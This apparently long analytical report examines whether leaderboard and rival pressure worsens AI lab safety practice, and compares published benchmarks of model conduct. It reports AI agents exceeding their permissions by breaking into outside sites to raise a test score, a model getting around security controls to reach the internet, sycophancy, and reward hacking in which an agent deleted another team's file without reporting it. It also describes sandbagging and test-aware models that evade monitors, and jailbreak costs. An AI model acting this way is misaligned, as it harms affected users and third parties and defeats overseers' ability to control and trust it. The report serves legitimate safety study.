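OpenAI tested for invented answers and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to decide whether a model could launch. Its managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few testers, and they relied on the metrics.

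The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

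OpenAI mentions neither a leaderboard nor a rival in its two accounts. The clicks came from its own users. The trial was private, but it resembled Arena because OpenAI's A/B tests include side-by-side comparisons. A lab can evidently choose a flattering model by popular vote without a public ranking, and closing Arena wouldn't have prevented this launch.

The case also adds to the evidence on what causes sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that preference training had little effect on it in three small open models, but OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified it in GPT-4o. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a very large public, used directly as a reward, may well have more influence than a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how the update would have behaved without those ratings.

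OpenAI had a commercial reason to use users' clicks as feedback, regardless of leaderboard rank, because a product that people open more often is worth more. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that relying more on this feedback significantly raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

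After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its review and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In effect, OpenAI sets and enforces this minimum standard itself. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), a column whose writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic also reduced how much people used it. OpenAI then spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to win that use back without bringing back the flattery.

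### The code red of December 2025

By that autumn OpenAI was losing ground to Google. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to Platformer, while use of ChatGPT had levelled off since the summer. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Google then released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks.

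On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Goldman (2025) describes it as an alarm over Gemini 3 and the wider race with rivals. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo, and other outlets have repeated parts of its reporting. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday, Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. Schechner and colleagues report that he proposed pausing side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

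Altman also told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues point out that these signals include the one-click feedback that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from it.

Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* quotes the Journal's report that Altman also wrote in the memo, "We should be at the top of things like LM arena." Altman was privately telling his staff what to aim for, so this is better evidence than a launch announcement that quotes a rank, since a company might advertise a rank it had never worked for. Together with Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4, the memo leaves little doubt that some labs have at times deliberately pursued Arena ranks.

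It is harder to say what the leaderboard added. Altman mentioned Arena as one example among "things like" it, and he was also worried about falling growth. Tangermann presents a more personable ChatGPT as Altman's way to reach the top of Arena, but this link may be the journalist's own interpretation. A company whose users were drifting to Gemini would have wanted to make more use of their feedback even without Arena. Climbing the leaderboard and attracting users also take much the same work, since a model that its own users like will usually do well with Arena's voters. The memo therefore doesn't show how much each aim mattered.

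### GPT-5.2's timing and conduct

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the company had brought the launch forward to answer Google. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, but "that’s not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI also said it had been building the model for many months and that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). If so, a working version existed before the code red.

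That is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI built the model hastily in response to the memo. But the company may still have moved the date, because managers can bring forward the launch of a model that is nearly ready. Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when confident that staff have followed the safety procedures. Checking that would require the original schedule and a record of the tests OpenAI planned and completed.

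If OpenAI did hurry, the model should have behaved worse as a result. OpenAI published its own safety tests on launch day in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and most of the results are as good as those of earlier models or better. The tests covered two versions, the quick Instant and the slower Thinking, which reasons before it answers.

OpenAI had other AI models read the reasoning of GPT-5.2 Thinking in a large sample of conversations from pre-release trials. These models judged it deceptive 1.6% of the time, much less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. Deception included inventing citations and lying about which tools the model had used. Both versions of GPT-5.2 also did better than GPT-5.1 on tests about suicide, mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

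Some results were worse. When the researchers removed the images from questions about images, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to make up an answer. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict instructions, such as replying only with a whole number, which left the model no way to object. Instant was easier than its predecessor to trick into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI attributed some of the difference to marking errors, but some of it was real. Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text, and OpenAI added safeguards around the model to compensate.

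OpenAI's marketing made a stronger claim about factual errors than its safety report did. Platformer repeats the claim that GPT-5.2 was 38% less prone to hallucinate on factual questions. In its safety report, OpenAI describes the Thinking version as about level with its predecessors, or slightly better. Both claims could be true if they are based on different tests.

Another weakness came to light only in April 2026, when OpenAI added tests of how easily a monitor can detect bad conduct by reading a model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat worse overall than GPT-5 Thinking. In tests of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, OpenAI found apparently genuine cases that the monitor had missed.

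On this evidence, GPT-5.2 behaved better than GPT-5.1 in more ways than it behaved worse. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that any model released during a race must be badly behaved. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and they can't measure how much better the model would have been after another month of work. They also provide little evidence about the effect of Altman's call to use more user signals, because GPT-5.2 was largely finished when he wrote the memo. Any effect would show up in later models.

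### Shorter tests and late safety reports

OpenAI first launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Staff told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to get ahead of Google's annual developer conference, and the model launched the day before it. OpenAI had also tested the model on Arena under a codename, and one of its researchers publicised the score on launch day. The conference date explains the rush that week much better than the leaderboard does, because Arena could have ranked the model in June just as well.

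Testing times at OpenAI seem to have kept shrinking. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises the accounts of eight people. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for the o3 model, and one of them called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

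The GPT-4 testers made their discovery long after a week-long test would have ended. Part of the reduction in testing time may be harmless, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a lab that has tested several similar models knows better where to look. But the testers complained that the tests had also become less thorough. They said some tests used earlier and weaker versions of a model than the one the public received. If so, even a long test could miss what the final version can do.

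TechBriefly attributes the rush to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors, particularly makers of open-weight models such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody mentions a leaderboard, but pressure from rivals can lead a lab to cut slow tests short just as pressure from a ranking would.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and announced that the model had gone straight to first place on Arena. It published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already done the safety tests. If so, the model was tested before release, and the delay only kept safety information from the public. Even then, Google publicized the model's rank weeks before it reported on the model's safety.

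xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in July 2025. It launched Grok 4 with a display of high test scores and no safety report at all, and published one only in August. Researchers at rival labs criticised the omission in public. The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X, which xAI blamed on a change to the chatbot's instructions. This was a serious failure of conduct, and it didn't delay the new model. Nothing public shows that xAI was chasing a rank, however, and a lab with little interest in safety reports might have left one out in any market.

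### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some labs take competitors' actions into account in their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous abilities, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise makes some of its safeguards depend partly on whether other labs adopt similar ones.

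Anthropic had made a firmer promise, which was to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused while the others continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June the company repeated the argument in more detail, saying that a lab that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead, Quartz (2026) reports. It said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in different countries to stop on the same terms and to check on one another, which is hard because a training run is easy to hide.

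Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares competition between labs to a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. If the labs are in that position, appeals to conscience won't achieve much, and only an agreement the labs can verify will help.

The policies refer to rivals rather than leaderboard ranks, but a capability leaderboard could still influence how labs apply them, because it shows every lab when a competitor has caught up. It doesn't measure the competitor's safeguards, which OpenAI's rule depends on. A lab that read only the leaderboard could conclude that the race had tightened without knowing whether its rival had been careful.

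### Labs that slowed down in 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down on their own more than once, which a lab in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never do.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release for four months and limited access to selected organisations. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this decision in October when he defended the company's record, along with its decision to turn away firms under Chinese control. Anthropic gave up sales in both cases. Holding Mythos back also meant that voters on public leaderboards couldn't compare it with its rivals, so Anthropic gave up whatever publicity a high rank would have brought.

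OpenAI's slowdown began with a security failure in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and another company, Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The test was internal, and the score was unrelated to OpenAI's place in any ranking. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

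The company gave its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and brought the story up to date in *Path to Astra* (2026). The main steps were these:

1. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
2. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, and slowed the model's release.
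3. On 18 August it announced that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
4. On 28 August it restarted that run under new security rules.
5. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said that a small group of testers would get its advanced hacking abilities first.

A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was already weeks late. OpenAI also described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

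After the extra work, Astra behaved much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into fulfilling forbidden hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the change, so the weeks of delay can account for only part of it. Astra was also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, as one would expect if work on capability and work on behavior don't conflict.

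OpenAI slowed down days after its closest rival, Anthropic, said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's decision doesn't fit a pure prisoner's dilemma. It probably slowed down because another breach would hurt it whatever Anthropic did, just as a disaster hurts the winner in the Armstrong race. Keeping staff was another reason to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Freedman also expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts would last.

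Anthropic also soon slowed down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet.

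Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for slowing AI development and listed what the company was already doing. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if progress was too slow, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving from building models to safety work. Anthropic also halted the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

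Unlike the earlier pauses, this one didn't follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the pause proactive, and that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial".

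In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. But he thinks that labs can also compete over safety, and in the November essay he explains how. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. In the two-task model, this competition for staff raises $v$, the reward for conduct. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and as a chief executive he has good reason to remember the cases that worked.

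Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. They may even have been relieved, as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. The delay also gave Anthropic an answer to the protesters and former allies who were accusing it of recklessness, which was useful less than two weeks after it had gone public.

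Anthropic was also ahead of its competitors. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a large lead on Arena's coding index shortly before the November announcement. In the Armstrong race, a large lead leaves room for caution, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were one point behind. OpenAI's pause is more surprising because, by Karpf's account, OpenAI was losing ground.

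Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term. He writes that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had a related complaint about the summer's pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that are predictable and that others can verify, because a lab that decides case by case when to slow down can also decide to stop doing so.

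All of these delays followed worries about hacking, theft or agents that exceed their permissions. None was over flattery or invented facts. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had a vague sense that something was wrong with GPT-4o's manner, but the company launched anyway. Labs seem much more willing to delay a release to prevent a sudden, public failure that would be expensive for them than to prevent a month of mildly flattering answers.

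### Leaderboards, rivalry and other explanations

The table separates cases in which someone named a leaderboard as an aim or reason from those in which people mentioned only rivals. Several labs advertised a rank or a test score at launch, but that alone doesn't count as a reason for the release decision.

| Case | Named as a reason | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Only rivalry, with Google | A fixed launch date |
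| Late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Neither, though Google advertised first place on Arena | Google regarded the release as experimental |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI, by April 2025 | Only rivalry | Possibly faster automated tests |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Neither | Reliance on users' approval, a wish for growth and no test for sycophancy |
| Grok 4 without a safety report, July 2025 | Neither, though xAI advertised test scores | Possibly low priority for safety reports at xAI |
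| Code red, December 2025 | A leaderboard, Arena, as well as rivalry | ChatGPT's use had levelled off while Gemini's grew |
| Timing of GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Only rivalry, which OpenAI denied had set the date | Many months of earlier development |
| Safety policies that depend on rivals, 2025–26 | Only rivalry | A belief that one lab's restraint does little if others carry on |
| Restricted access to Claude Mythos, 2026 | Neither | The model's hacking abilities |
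| OpenAI's pause and the delay to Astra, 2026 | Neither; rivalry made the delay costly | The Hugging Face breach, Astra's hacking abilities and the risk of losing staff |
| Anthropic's delay and halt to general release, November 2026 | Neither; rivalry made the delay costly | Security and alignment work, public criticism and a lead over rivals |

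## Public scores for conduct and their combination with capability scores

If competition for rank made models behave badly, the models at the top of the leaderboards would probably behave worst. Researchers can check this because several groups now test conduct separately from capability and compare the two.

### Whether higher-ranked models behave worse

*PropensityBench* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. It measures how inclined models are to misuse dangerous abilities when they work as agents, and subtracts the result from 100 to get a safety score. The correlation between safety and Arena rating was about 0.10, which means that Arena ratings account for about 1% of the variation in safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of Arena, had one of the worst safety scores, but higher-rated models didn't generally score worse.

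In other tests, the relationship between capability and conduct depends on the kind of conduct. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, models that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely. The comparison leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so a weak agent couldn't look safe by getting nothing done. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, more capable models behaved hardly any better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models, but it avoided harm barely better than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower.

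This difference roughly fits the two-task model, since careful computer use probably overlaps with capability more than avoiding social harm does. But the correlations are unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, the size of the correlation between capability and misalignment scores fell from 0.45 to 0.16 when the researchers increased the number of models from 21 to 40. The margin of error for the second figure still included a value close to the first.

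Even a correlation near zero wouldn't show that leaderboards do no harm, because the labs with the highest-ranked models tend to have the most money and staff, and their spending on conduct could hide some harm from rank pressure.

### When safety tests measured capability

Only a few years ago, researchers could hardly have made these comparisons. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) pointed out that labs reported capability in a fairly standard way but had no such standard for safety. Many of the safety tests that did exist also measured much the same thing as capability tests, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed. Their method had three steps:

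1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of those scores that varied most from model to model. It captured 70.8% of all the variation, so they used it as a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by that score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

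Arena scores had a 62% correlation with capability, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, had a 79% correlation. Researchers at the time used both as measures of alignment. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A lab could therefore raise its "alignment" scores by training a larger model and advertise the increase as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

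If a safety test's scores correlate strongly with capability, adding the test to a capability index would barely change the order of the models, although the index would appear to take conduct into account. A low correlation doesn't make a safety test good, however, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

### Four public scores for conduct

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, began ranking models by the strength of their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests even when someone tries to trick it. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as hacking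 or chemical weapons. They then estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for hacking alone |

These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. Expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models, so the estimates are probably too reassuring. FAR.AI also points out that someone refused by one model can try another, so public safety depends most on the widely available model with the weakest safeguards.

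Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a broader set of tests on 1 December, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times.

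| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between the top models mean little. The ranking also depends on the test. For example, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

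Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. Safeguards that rarely fail on a single attempt may therefore offer limited protection against a persistent attacker, unless the lab notices and blocks them.

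Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a third score, the Safety Index, on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers, giving refusals more weight. For now it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as those involving child safety and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis plans to add deception and sycophancy in future versions.

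The Safety Index tests proprietary models through their makers' services, which may include filters around the model. It tests open-weight models without such filters, because an attacker could run them that way. This is a sensible way to estimate the danger to the public, but part of any gap between the two groups comes from the filters rather than from how the models behave.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. For the July edition, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The last three failed. No company got higher than a C− for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping far more powerful AI under control.

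This is the only one of the four scores that could penalise a lab for doing too little testing before a release, because its indicators include risk assessment and governance as well as test results. But customers can't use a company's grade to work out which of its models behaves best. The July edition uses evidence only up to 3 June, so it leaves out the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later in the year.

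### Models of similar capability

The cost of breaking the four frontier models in FAR.AI's tests differed more than a hundredfold. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also found that models from different organisations differed in safety even when they scored similarly on two knowledge tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that Claude models were especially resilient and that results fluctuated more among Gemini and Llama models. It attributes changes between generations largely to how labs align and fine-tune their models, and not only to computing power or general ability.

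All these labs face the same leaderboards, but models of similar rank behave differently. Rank pressure alone therefore doesn't determine conduct, and a lab's own priorities, methods and customers must matter a great deal. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class with an existing defence, so the labs with weak safeguards hadn't reached a technical limit.

Comparisons between labs can't measure the effect of the leaderboards. Suppose rank pressure lowers every lab's conduct score by 10 points, taking a careful lab from 95 to 85 and a careless one from 60 to 50. The gap is 35 points before and after, so comparing the two labs would not reveal the loss. Similarly, in the two-task model, a larger reward for rank reduces conduct effort by the same amount at both labs, unless one of them is already making none.

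Conduct also varies between models from the same lab. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and its Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Some of Google's improvement may come from comparing a small, fast model with larger ones, but conduct can evidently improve a lot between releases while a lab remains under pressure to rank highly.

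### Making one number from two scores

Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index instead of adding them together. Some of its capability scores also measure conduct a little. Its Decision Index, for models that make judgements about documents and similar material, includes a hallucination test and an exam that lets the model decline to answer. A publisher who wanted conduct to influence a single ranking more would need a composite score, which combines several measures into one number using chosen weights.

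The publisher first has to put the measures on a common scale, and the choice of conversion can matter as much as the weights. If a publisher using FAR.AI's estimates gives 100 points to a model that costs $14,000 to break, and awards points in proportion to cost, a model that costs $58 to break gets 0.4 points and one that costs $300 gets 2. If each tenfold increase in cost instead adds the same number of points, starting from zero at $10, the two models get 24 and 47. Both conversions are defensible, but the second makes weak safeguards look much less alarming.

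Now suppose three models already have capability and conduct scores out of 100, and that capability has a weight of 80% and conduct 20%. If $x$ is capability and $y$ is conduct, two common formulas are

$$\text{average} = 0.8x + 0.2y \qquad\qquad \text{geometric mean} = x^{0.8} \times y^{0.2}$$

| Model | Capability | Conduct | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | **80** | 76.5 |
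| B | 80 | 70 | 78 | **77.9** |
| C | 70 | 90 | 74 | 73.6 |

Model A comes first on the average despite its poor conduct. Its 10-point lead over B in capability adds 8 points to its average relative to B's, while its 30-point deficit in conduct subtracts only 6. Statisticians use the term compensation when a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. An average allows this at a fixed rate, here four conduct points for each capability point.

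The geometric mean lets high capability offset poor conduct less than the average does. A very low score pulls the composite down sharply, and a conduct score of zero makes it zero. Improving model A's conduct by one point raises its composite as much as improving its capability by 0.56 points, compared with 0.25 under the average. For model C, which already behaves well, the equivalent is only 0.19 points. The geometric mean therefore gives the developer of the badly behaved model the most reason to improve its conduct.

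The weights can also change the winner. With the average, A comes first if the weight on conduct is below 25%, B if it is between 25% and a third, and C if it is more than a third. With the geometric mean, B wins over a wider range, from about 17% to 35%. A publisher who favoured any one of the three models could find a reasonable-sounding weight that put it first.

Even the geometric mean depends on the scale. Suppose the publisher compresses the conduct scores into the range from 50 to 100, so that A gets 70, B gets 85 and C gets 95. Their order on conduct stays the same, but A now comes first on the geometric mean, with 85.6 to B's 81.0. The weights haven't changed, but conduct counts for less because the gaps between its scores have shrunk.

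A minimum conduct score avoids some of these problems. If a model needs at least 60 for conduct to be ranked, A drops out and B comes first under either formula, however capable A is. FAR.AI has published a minimum of this kind for safeguards, the Minimal Standard, which requires protection only against attacks that other labs already defend against. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make it a condition of buying AI systems.

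A floor's weakness is that a tiny difference can decide whether a model qualifies. Suppose a ranking excluded any agent that cheated in more than 5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 would qualify with its measured rate of 4.1%, but its true rate could be as high as 7.8%. The publisher could require the top of the margin of error to be below 5%, which would exclude Opus 5.5 until more tests narrowed the margin enough. That would be safer for users but could unfairly exclude a model that meets the standard.

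### Disagreement about weights

A score that combines honesty with coding ability depends on how much weight each gets, and no calculation can settle that. The same problem arises when combining different kinds of conduct. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. If a conduct score covered only those two areas and weighted them equally, the average model would score 60%. Giving misinformation 80% of the weight would raise the model's score to 81% with no change in its behavior.

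The Future of Life Institute lets each expert choose their own weights, then averages the experts' grades. This keeps any one person's opinion from deciding the result, but the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Artificial Analysis avoids many disputes by leaving out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. A lab can therefore earn a high safety score even if its model flatters users.

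The simplest answer is to publish capability and conduct scores in separate columns. None of the three models in the example is better than another on both scores, so each could be the right choice for somebody. A bank could reject any model scoring below 80 for conduct, and a programmer working alone on harmless code might prefer A. But readers can still sort the table by capability and ignore conduct, and journalists would probably report whichever column is more exciting.

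### Needless refusals

A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* addresses this with 450 prompts that mix harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe, so a model must tell them apart to score well.

The Safety Index takes the same approach. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight. If that weight were 70%, for example, a model that refused everything would score 70. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.5, so refusing everything would be a poor strategy.

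*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers are starting to include helpfulness in their definition of a safe answer, for example by giving credit to a model that explains why it can't help. This scoring would reward explained refusals, which also lose fewer votes on Arena.

Like capability tests, conduct tests become worse at distinguishing between models as the models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab already lists XSTest as saturated, and in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models with scores on a jailbreak test refused every request. Such a test can still identify a badly behaved model, but it can't rank the 11 with perfect scores.

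### Training for the safety test

Labs can train on conduct tests just as they can on capability tests. This does no harm if the model learns to behave better in general, but a model that has only learned the test items will get a good score and behave as badly as before.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It also collects new attacks through public competitions with prize money. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and got past their safeguards 157,308 times. FAR.AI did not publish some of its attacks. Four of the five tests in the Safety Index are public, so outsiders can check them, but labs can also train on them. The fifth is Artificial Analysis' own and tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

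A test can also differ too much from real use. MLCommons warns that its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* uses single artificial prompts and doesn't test longer conversations. This limitation is serious because, according to Faisal, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A model could refuse every prompt in such a test and still comply when someone kept asking.

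### Models that recognise tests

Private test items don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell, and that they may then give the answers their testers expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder.

A model that recognises tests can score better than a safer model that doesn't. Suppose model P misbehaves in 20% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will then misbehave in only 2% of tests. Model Q never recognises a test and misbehaves 5% of the time everywhere. P gets the better score, even though Q misbehaves a quarter as often in real use. Adding more tests of the same kind would make this ranking look more certain without correcting it.

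Designers can make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to give models realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Checking real work is the best remedy in principle, because that is where a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is most likely to show its bad behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute has warned policymakers that monitoring is improving too slowly compared with the models.

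Audits of real use are also hard to turn into a public ranking. Labs hold the records, users have a right to privacy, and customers do different work at each lab, so a lab whose customers mostly write code would see different failures from one whose customers ask for medical advice. A fair comparison would require outside auditors to examine similar tasks at several labs, using the same definition of misbehaviour.

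### Who pays the testers

Outside testers need money and access to models, and both can come from the labs they judge. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Artificial Analysis developed the risk classification behind its Safety Index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models.

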